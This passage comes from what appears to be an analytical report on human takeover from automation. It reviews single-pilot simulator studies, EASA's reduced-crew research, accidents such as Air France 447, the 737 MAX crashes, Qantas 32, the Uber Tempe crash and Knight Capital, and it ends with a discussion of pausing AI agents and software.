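The generator result, in which lone pilots were as quick as full crews, measures the time to start any electrical checklist, including the wrong ones, while the hydraulic result measures the time to start the right one, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Once pilots had begun the hydraulic checklist, they took 3.3 minutes on average to complete it, with no significant difference between arrangements. Most of the lone pilots' delay in handling the hydraulic failure therefore came before they started the checklist.

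Two of the six lone pilots also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One, a captain, asked to circle while he worked on the problem. He meant to set the autopilot to hold the aircraft's altitude but selected a different mode, and when he slowed down, the aircraft sank almost 2,000 feet before he noticed. The other, a first officer, left the autopilot off while he read the checklists. The aircraft was well balanced and kept to its path, and it began to descend by itself when it reached the planned point. He re-engaged the autopilot almost ten minutes and 12,000 feet later. The controller had cleared him to descend, so he broke no rule, but he had not expected the descent. He said afterwards that he "had nobody to fly the airplane or monitor the systems."

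Kramer and colleagues saw nothing similar in the other 12 flights. The difference between two cases in six flights and none in 12 could still be chance (*p* is about 0.10 by the same kind of calculation). The two cases are worrying, though, because in both the pilot was busy with the failure when a second pilot would have been watching the altitude.

A returning colleague can also cause mistakes. In one crew, the first officer had the checklist open on his lap when the captain came back. Without a full briefing, the captain assumed that the first officer had already done the early items, so he started further down. As a result, nobody switched off the overheating pumps, which could have burnt out or caught fire, or turned on the standby rudder.

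All 18 crews landed safely after the leak as well. *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations* (Faulhaber, 2019) summarises papers on the experiment's other flights. These papers describe critical workload for lone pilots when something had gone wrong. On normal flights, lone pilots and crews rated their workload almost the same at the time, but a questionnaire afterwards showed a significant difference.

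### Short approaches in a German simulator

Faulhaber, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, wanted to resolve that inconsistency. Fourteen pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator by hand through the last two and a half minutes before landing at Frankfurt. Each pilot flew in calm air, in turbulence and with an engine fire, both alone and with a colleague in each condition. Half of them flew alone first. Because every pilot flew both ways, differences in skill between pilots could not distort the comparison, whereas they could in the NASA and FAA experiment.

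In calm air the average workload rating was 38 out of 100 with or without a colleague. In turbulence it was 43 alone and 38 together, and with the engine fire it was 57 alone and 50 together. The overall effect of flying alone was not significant (*p* = 0.135). Two of the rating's six components did differ significantly, with lone pilots reporting more time pressure (49 against 41, *p* = 0.013) and more frustration (38 against 30, *p* = 0.019). But testing six components makes a chance finding more likely, and neither result meets the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that corrects for this.

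The pilots' behaviour is more informative than their ratings. Four of the 14 carried out the engine-fire procedure in full with a colleague, but skipped it or gave up partway when alone. One pilot remarked that doing it with nobody watching would be risky. Of the other ten, six ignored the procedure whether alone or with a colleague, judging it better to concentrate on landing, and four carried it out both times. Leaving it out may well have been the right decision with a landing a minute or two away.

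One pilot flying alone crashed after mistaking a warning that the landing gear was still up for the engine-fire alarm, which had sounded earlier. The pilot realised the mistake too late. Pilots in the two-person flights also forgot the landing checklist when something distracted them, but their colleagues reminded them. Faulhaber noticed that nine of the 14 pilots talked to themselves when alone, and some made the same calls they would normally make to a partner.

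### One pilot alone in the cruise

Manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider a more limited change, in which both pilots fly the takeoff and landing but one rests during the cruise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". It commissioned research on the idea, mainly from Dutch and German aerospace institutes. The project's simulator studies and final report came out in 2025.

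One study in Niedermeier and Buch's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. On each flight, the captain left and the junior pilot flew alone until something went wrong. When called, the captain came back within a few minutes but had to sit and watch until 15 minutes after the call, to imitate someone recovering from sleep. The captains had actually been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar. No crew flew with both pilots present throughout, so the study shows what can happen to a lone pilot but not how much difference the captain's absence made.

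On one flight, over the Atlantic, a hydraulic system overheated ten minutes after the captain left. As the captain returned to his seat, a second system began to leak, and the aircraft displayed a red message to land as soon as possible. All nine lone pilots switched off the correct pumps. They rated the mental demand of the period on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answered 0, two answered 10, and the median was 7.9. Pilots may use such scales differently, but a spread that wide suggests that an average is a poor guide to whether a particular pilot could cope. The ratings probably also understate how demanding it is to work alone, because six of the nine captains started helping before their 15 minutes were up.

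One pilot flying alone accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another warning sounded. Several pilots said that the A350 made the job easy and that it would have been much harder in an older Airbus.

The lone pilots also had to decide whether to wait for the captain, who has final responsibility for the flight. Despite the red message, one flew on towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, until the captain could take part. Across both scenarios in the study, the junior pilot began a diversion without waiting in eight of 18 flights, and in four of those eight the crew later chose a different airport. In a dynamic system, waiting for a second person therefore uses up available time before that person has done any work.

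In the other scenario, a passenger fell ill. According to reports from the cabin, the passenger got worse, then better, then much worse. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, deteriorated until the airport closed. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after one of the first two reports. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing.

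One of them decided on Lisbon, having missed the news that it had closed. He noticed the mistake when the captain returned and they reviewed the facts and options together. They diverted to Faro instead and lost a few minutes. The project's final report treats this as an example of how vulnerable one person's decisions are. It is a fair example of how a second pilot can help, but being alone was not the only cause of the mistake. In another crew, the captain was already back in the cockpit but picked Lisbon after missing the same kind of notice. That crew later settled on Rabat.

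The returning captains rated their own situation awareness higher than the lone pilots rated theirs, even in the hydraulic failure, where the median scores were 47 and 33 on a scale from 4 to 70. Many said the A350's status displays had brought them up to date quickly. However, Niedermeier and Buch did not test what the captains knew, and people cannot easily allow for facts they don't know they missed.

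### Waking the second pilot

Nobody slept in the study above, but Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in which the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. The crews arrived at 3:00 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep, and the first officer's rest began at 6:30 a.m.

In three crews, the captain woke the first officer after a little over an hour of rest because the destination had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer rested for the full two and a half hours and had been awake for about an hour when the fire started. The experiment therefore compared a second pilot who had just woken with one who had been awake for about an hour, with two people in the cockpit in both cases.

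| Average time from the fire warning | Just woken (3 crews) | Awake about an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| First extinguisher fired | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Second extinguisher fired | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The urgent steps took practically the same time. Much of the large difference in the last row comes from a single crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, which is not an urgent step. With five crews, Fischer and colleagues ran no significance tests.

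The average timings also hide the fact that one crew effectively had a single pilot. One of the three first officers who had just woken said he was not fit to act, and the captain dealt with the fire alone. The captain succeeded, though he said it took more effort.

The conditions were fairly favorable for the sleepers. The two whose sleep the researchers could record had slept for 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep, about four minutes before the fire. Without the airport closure, the fire would have woken them. According to earlier research that the project reviewed, sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe an emergency that leaves much less time. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, people have about 15 to 30 seconds before they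 can no longer act usefully. Zon and Roelen doubt that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

The captains who stayed on duty were not in good condition either. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. One suggested that in an emergency, a pilot tired from a long spell alone at the controls might be a bigger problem than one who had just woken up. The short night before the experiment must explain part of this fatigue, but we can't tell how much without a comparison flight.

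### What pilots said in a survey

The project also surveyed European pilots about incapacitation, which means a pilot becoming unable to do the job. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025), 4,161 of the 6,300 respondents provided information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed "subtle incapacitation" in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would be once or twice a year for somebody who flies 800 hours a year.

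The survey did not define the term, and many of the reported cases were probably severe tiredness. The answers also depend on memory, and pilots who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. But pilots could report only the cases they noticed, so the true rate could be higher. Even with this uncertainty, the survey suggests that a second pilot is useful for noticing when the first is no longer fit to fly, which the simulator experiments barely tested. A badly impaired pilot flying alone may not notice the problem.

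Pilots in the survey were also concerned that the work they now manage as a crew would become unsustainable for one person during take-off, landing and emergencies. They know the work well, but most have presumably never flown an airliner alone through an emergency, so their answers are more useful for finding hazards than for estimating how often a lone pilot would run out of time.

### What the project concluded

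The final report by Zon and Roelen examines whether flying with one pilot in the cruise can be as safe as flying with two throughout, and concludes that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA says more cautiously that, taking the current cockpit design as a reference and "within the limits of the research", equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its main concerns are detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks by a colleague, and a lone pilot's inability to go to the toilet. Several of these have little to do with how fast one person can work.

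Two-pilot flying is the existing standard, so anyone who wants to change it has to show that the replacement is as good. They can fail to do so because the replacement is worse or because there isn't enough evidence either way. Such a failure therefore does not mean that the replacement has been found unsafe.

All six lone pilots who faced the generator failure landed safely, but six flights are too few to establish that the risk is low. If the true chance of a crash were 39%, six safe landings in a row would still happen about one time in 20, so the result is consistent with a crash rate that no airline would tolerate as well as with a rate close to zero. Faulhaber's experiment, in which one of 14 lone flights with an engine fire crashed, leaves a similarly wide range. Experiments of this size can reveal ways for things to go wrong, but they cannot show that one pilot is as safe as two when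 serious accidents are very rare with either.

Zon and Roelen say repeatedly that the manufacturers had not given details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck had the same problem in their study of fully single-pilot airliners, which concluded that several significant issues need solving first. EASA has responded by concentrating its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. It says any later reduction in crew would depend on that technology proving beneficial in normal two-pilot service.

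### Manufacturers and pilots' associations

According to Zon and Roelen, manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to handle long stretches of the cruise, given new procedures and training. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list the aims that Airbus presented in 2022, which include detecting a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reducing workload, giving more help with system failures and making errors less likely. These aims are sensible and match most of EASA's concerns. By setting them, Airbus also in effect acknowledges that the aircraft would have to change.

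Supporters can also point to history. Airliners once had cockpit crews of up to five, and Faulhaber cites a 2007 review that found that reducing them to two caused no safety problems where adequate technology replaced the people. Going from two to one is a bigger step, because it removes the last person who can check the pilot's work or take over.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main North American pilots' union, takes the opposite side. Its 2019 white paper is titled *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. Kramer and colleagues quote its 2011 white paper, which calls a well-trained pilot "the critical center point of aircraft systems safety". They accept this view but note that hardly anyone had data on how many accidents pilots prevent, which is why they ran their experiment.

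If airlines flew with one pilot instead of two, they would save on salaries and pilots would lose jobs. Fischer and colleagues spent ten months looking for volunteers and found five crews. They suggest that the political sensitivity of the subject may be one reason so few volunteered, along with the hours and the lack of pay.

### Cockpits designed for two

All of these experiments used a cockpit designed for two people and had one pilot work alone for at least part of the time. Some of the lone pilots' difficulties clearly came from the cockpit. During the hydraulic failure, one lone pilot had to unstrap himself to lower the landing gear by hand. After the generator failure, lone pilots rated the physical demand at 71 out of 100, while the flying pilots in the other arrangements gave average ratings in the thirties, although the difference was not significant. A cockpit with the handbook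 on a screen and every switch within reach might remove much of this extra work without helping the pilot think faster.

The pilots had also trained for years to work in pairs. Kramer and colleagues gave them no practice in flying the 737 alone and told them to follow their airlines' normal procedures, which assume a second pilot. Regulators already allow a single pilot to fly some small jets, such as the HondaJet. For these aircraft, they assess the workload and cockpit layout with one person in mind and require equipment such as a working autopilot. A fairer test of what one person can do would use such a cockpit and pilots trained to fly it alone, perhaps with a colleague on the ground to help.

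Other features of the experiments also made the lone pilots' task easier than it would be in a real emergency. The pilots were in a simulator and must have expected something to fail. In both NASA and FAA failures described here, the aircraft was close to its destination with the route already loaded. Kramer and colleagues warn that their results may be optimistic for that reason. The A350 correctly diagnosed its own hydraulic faults and gave the pilot the steps to take. Some of the A350 pilots suggested that future studies use vaguer failures, with less fuel or less time to spare.

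The most serious limitation of these experiments for judging what one person can finish before a deadline is that they involved little time pressure. Most of the failures happened at cruising altitude, where a pilot could take three minutes to find a checklist and still land safely. Only the German approaches had a fixed end a couple of minutes away, and there the pilots could skip the fire procedure and land. None of the experiments gave a lone pilot an unfamiliar fault that required a full diagnosis and a difficult choice within a few minutes.

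## What accident investigations and operating records show

Real emergencies have combined unfamiliar faults with short deadlines, a combination mostly missing from the simulator studies. Investigators can often use recorders and cameras to reconstruct these emergencies almost to the second, but they cannot rerun them with one more or one fewer person. An accident report can therefore show what a crew did with its time, but not what a different crew would have done.

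### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It had three pilots so that they could rest during the long flight. At about 2:00 a.m. the captain left the cockpit, and two co-pilots flew on over the Atlantic. Ten minutes later ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

The table is based on *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French investigation authority. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

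| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The less experienced co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 45 seconds | The second co-pilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
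| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The speed readings recovered by themselves in about a minute, much as the harmless declines did in Kerstholt's runner task. Until then, the pilots mainly needed to hold the aircraft level and add a little thrust. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and then stalled.

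The crew had much less time to recover than the four and a half minutes the aircraft took to reach the sea. Before the stall warning, a gentle descent would have been enough. BEA thought that, by about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered.

The pilots had to work out that their speed readings were wrong, and then that the aircraft had stalled. They never recognised the stall. The failure messages did not lead them to a procedure, and another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He cut the thrust at one point and applied full thrust at another, which are responses to opposite problems. Later the speed readings dropped out again and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft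 was still stalled. When he lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings returned and the warning started again.

Two pilots were in the cockpit, so a shortage of people does not explain this accident. The second co-pilot did part of a second pilot's job when he noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, and the nose came down to about 6 degrees. Then he went back to looking for the fault. He switched the source of the speed data, which accidentally prolonged the loss of the reading on his colleague's display, then concentrated on getting the captain back. BEA found that the problem was harder to solve because the two men did not share their intentions. Less than a minute after the stall warning began, the second co-pilot took over the controls, and his colleague took them back almost at once without saying so.

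The captain had seen none of this when he arrived. In the invented 200-second emergency, a helper who needed a 30-second briefing still saved some time. Here the co-pilots could not brief the captain, because they did not understand what had happened either. They told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He would have had to question them about the sequence of events to catch up, and BEA thought the situation was too urgent for that.

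A lone pilot would not necessarily have done better. The second co-pilot's requests to descend brought the crew closest to recovering, and a lone pilot would have had no one to make them. But the right actions were few and simple, and any of the three could have carried them out in seconds. The crew used up the time trying to understand what was happening, and extra people help with that only if at least one of them understands it.

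### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

MCAS, the software that forced down the noses of the two 737 MAX aircraft, tilted the horizontal part of the tail whenever a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both accident flights one sensor was wrong, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 on the second.

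According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it immediately and then follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off electric power to the tail's trim motor with two switches. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", which brought less demanding safety requirements.

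Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail and not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

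According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, Boeing's assessment assumed that crews would respond within three seconds, but two Lion Air crews each took about eight. Both crews met the fault in the same aircraft, one the evening before the crash and the other on the accident flight.

The evening crew landed safely, so their flight is the most useful comparison in the case. After correcting the nose several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut the power to the trim motor, and the problem stopped. When he restored the power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. He did not know that MCAS existed, but he had found by trial how to stop it. The crew went through three checklists and flew the rest of the way trimming by hand.

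The next morning's crew, on 29 October 2018, had the wing flaps extended for almost two minutes, which happened to disable MCAS. After retracting them, the crew corrected the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not fully correct the last few movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Both crews took about eight seconds to respond at first, so the slow start does not explain why only one crashed. The second crew had several more minutes after that and spent much of that time undoing what the software did.

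On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew got further with the diagnosis. By then the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure that required pilots to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off. After the second nose-down movement the pilots discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the crew had to correct that while pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact they apparently restored the power and made two brief corrections. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

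Both accident crews had two pilots, so the accidents cannot be explained simply by one person being too few. The crew that landed also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who by some press accounts suggested using the switches. If so, the crew may have needed a third person with no other tasks. But the crews also differed in experience and in how they shared the work, and one successful flight is not enough to show how much each difference mattered. In Fortune (2018), a former airline pilot named Cox asked why one crew had coped and the next had not, and why the airline had not repaired the aircraft between the two flights.

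The evidence against the three-second assumption is stronger than the evidence about crew size. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes Indonesian investigators telling victims' families that the assumptions had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". They also said that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB reached a similar view of the assumptions, though its chairman stressed that it had not analysed what the accident pilots did.

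### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 an Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Sydney when one of its four engines blew apart. *Uncontained Failure* (Lacagnina, 2013) describes how pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The aircraft was carrying 469 people, including five pilots, two of them extra captains carrying out a routine check of the crew.

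The damage was far worse than on Air France 447, where the aircraft itself was sound. But the A380 could still fly steadily on its remaining engines, so the crew chose to delay landing until they knew which systems still worked and whether a heavy aircraft with damaged brakes could stop on the runway. They circled near Singapore and worked through the failure messages for about 50 minutes. They calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare, and landed safely nearly two hours after take-off. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the Australian investigators' report, credits the crew with managing the situation and completing the required actions for many system failures.

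Some of the five pilots could fly and talk to the controller while others did the calculations, and one could go into the cabin to look at the wing. A lone pilot would have had to do these jobs in turn or leave some out. However, the crew also had plenty of time. If a lone pilot had needed twice as long for the failure messages, the flight would have lasted about 50 minutes longer, and nobody knows whether the leaking, damaged aircraft could have flown that long. The flight shows what a large crew can do when the aircraft stays stable, but it does not prove that one pilot would have failed.

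### The Tempe crash

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 that unfolded within a few seconds, with one operator in the car. Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo, which was going about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road away from any crosswalk.

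| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself in the right-hand lane | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer round an object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
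| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, and holds off braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control as she turns the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the alert came too late for anything to prevent the crash, so the operator could have avoided it only by noticing the pedestrian without a warning.

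An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. This estimate is a little cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. By the formula used earlier for drivers approaching an obstacle, full braking could have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before impact, which would leave roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. The operator looked up at about 1.1 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react in time.

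Three or four seconds is enough for most attentive people, though some drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiments never responded to a hazard in front of them. In this case the operator only had to brake, which one person could easily do, but she was not paying attention. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described such distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

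Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB criticised this decision. The emergency lasted five seconds, which was hardly enough time for two people to divide the work of responding, but a colleague in the next seat might have shouted a warning, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people.

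Better automation might have helped more than a second person. The Volvo came with emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have avoided fewer collisions. Still, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for this kind of emergency.

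### Single-pilot Citation jets

Accidents are weak evidence of how often lone operators succeed. The Cessna Citation, a small business jet, might offer better evidence, because single pilots have flown some versions that normally require two for more than forty years. The FAA approved some Citations under its rules for small aeroplanes, and one pilot may fly these if the aircraft has the right equipment. It approved others, often heavier, under its rules for transport aircraft, which require two pilots. From 1984 it granted exemptions that let one pilot fly the second group too.

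The FAA ended the single-pilot exemptions in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) explains why it first granted them. When people raised safety concerns in 1984, the agency answered that no data specifically showed single-pilot flights in the lighter versions of the aircraft to be less safe than two-pilot flights in the heavier ones. It added that exemptions would give operators more flexibility, lower their costs and produce data that could help it decide whether to change the general rules. In 2025, EASA similarly lacked evidence about airliners but drew the opposite conclusion.

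The FAA now says it has evidence of harm. It looked at 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted jets, flown by one pilot, had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as comparable Citations that the rules allow one pilot to fly. This suggests that something about the exempted flights was more dangerous, but because both groups had a single pilot, the comparison cannot show how much a second pilot would have helped.

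The FAA's comparison may not show that the flights were more dangerous, because it divided the accidents by the number of aircraft, not by the hours they flew. If one fleet of 100 jets has four accidents in a year and another fleet of 100 has two, but each jet in the first flies 400 hours and each jet in the second flies 200, the accident rate per hour is the same. The exempted jets are also older designs, and the notice does not give the number of accidents, so readers cannot judge how much of the difference might be chance.

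The other main reason was that many of the organisations involved had broken the rules. The exemptions mostly belonged to training companies, which trained and checked pilots to fly alone. In a review that began in 2024, the FAA found incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper checks, some with falsified records. Of the 14 training providers in one category that held exemptions, 13 lost them or failed to get an extension because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the agency's questions. Some of the pilots flying alone may therefore never have had the training that was supposed to make it safe, in which case the accident record partly reflects bad training.

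The notice also mentions two fatal accidents in 2025. One killed six people on board near San Diego, six months after the pilot had received an improper check. The other killed seven at Statesville, North Carolina. Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that the second aircraft carried a qualified captain and his son, a pilot who was not qualified as a co-pilot on that jet. Both investigations were still open when the FAA published its notice, so neither accident is yet evidence about flying alone.

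The National Business Aviation Association and Citation Jet Pilots objected that the change took effect without direct notice to operators. Citation Jet Pilots has made freedom-of-information requests for the data behind the decision. The requests are reasonable, since accident counts, hours flown and the number of pilots on each flight would settle much of the doubt. Whatever those figures are, the FAA may well have been right to end a scheme whose conditions many training companies ignored. But after forty years of exemptions, no one has yet published a comparison of the same jets flown by one pilot and by two.

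### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know how each case ended, and this affects how the crew's use of time looks. Neither the Air France 447 crew nor the Qantas crew knew how long it had. To a reader who knows that Air France 447 had stalled, 54 seconds of stall warning seem like ample time to lower the nose, but the pilots heard that warning among other alerts and had reasons to distrust it. BEA allows for this by presenting most of its statements about their thoughts as possibilities. Hindsight can also make a successful crew look better. The Qantas pilots' 50 minutes of checking look prudent because the aircraft held together, but if the wing had failed after 40 minutes, people would probably have blamed them for not landing sooner.

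A larger problem is that investigators rarely study takeovers that go well. For example, a search of accident reports might find ten failed takeovers by lone pilots and ten by crews of two. If lone pilots handled 1,000 such emergencies and crews handled 10,000, the lone pilots failed ten times as often, but if those totals were swapped, the crews did. The accident reports would look the same in both cases because they leave out the successes.

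The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash shows how easily a crew's success can go unnoticed. The captain told an engineer about the warnings, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. Had it not crashed then, few people outside the airline would have heard that the earlier crew had kept control despite MCAS. After Air France 447, BEA did look for such cases. It studied earlier failures of airspeed readings on similar Airbuses in the cruise and found that those crews had often doubted the stall warning too. Doubting the warning therefore cannot fully explain the accident, since those crews survived. Qantas 32 is a rare success that was fully investigated, but the investigation took place because an engine exploded.

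Companies could collect the missing cases from ordinary operations. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Through those checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Reviewing a random sample would have shown how often operators looked away without harm and how often they took over successfully. Outside transport, even failures seldom get a detailed public investigation, apart from a few spectacular ones such as the trading firm Knight Capital's in 2012.

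## Trading software and AI agents

Trading systems act faster than a person can follow, and people now run several AI agents at once. But a person can often pause software, unlike an aircraft in flight. Someone taking over from software may therefore have no deadline, or may have one that remains even after they pause it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the stock market by mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

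Knight's order router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying the marker worked correctly on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the function. An order for 500 shares, for example, would keep producing trades long after Knight had bought all 500.

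From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to trace the fault before it did serious harm. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but trading did not stop when the position passed it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large position was coming from.

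The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Going back to the previous version is a common response to trouble after an update, but here it made the problem worse because the marker then started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

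A team was handling the problem, so the case does not show that one person would have been too few. The order does not describe who did what during the 45 minutes. A lone engineer with the authority to disconnect the router might have lost less than a team trying to repair it, or might have spent just as long looking for the cause. As on Air France 447, extra people did not help much while none of them understood the fault.

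A second person would have been most useful several days earlier, when the software was being installed. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that check could have been done without time pressure. The SEC also criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If the losses built up evenly, each minute of hesitation cost about $10 million. But disconnecting would have interrupted customers' orders, so an employee who was unsure about the fault had a reason to hesitate.

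### Stopping, understanding and continuing

Taking over from software can involve stopping it, understanding what it has done, and continuing its task by hand. Stopping it may take a single command, and the person needs to know only that something is wrong. Understanding what it has done takes longer. Continuing its task requires that understanding and the skill to do the work. At Knight, staff had to disconnect the router to stop the software, and find the old code on the eighth server to understand what it had done. To continue its task, they would have had to handle customers' orders some other way while getting rid of billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

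Pausing the automation removes the deadline for taking back control if nothing that matters changes during the pause. This is true of much coding work, where an agent edits a copy of a program that nobody is using yet. A developer can stop the agent and read the changes later. There may still be a release date, but the code will not get worse in the meantime.

Pausing the software does not remove the deadline when its effects continue. After Knight stopped the orders, it still held the shares, and their prices kept moving. Similarly, if an agent running an online shop sets the wrong prices, pausing it leaves those prices on the site, where they might cost the shop $200 a minute. Closing the shop might reduce the loss to $50 a minute in missed sales. If a person needs 30 minutes to find and correct the error, closing the shop first reduces the total loss from $6,000 to $1,500. The person is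 still under time pressure, but much less. If the alarm is false, however, the shop loses sales unnecessarily.

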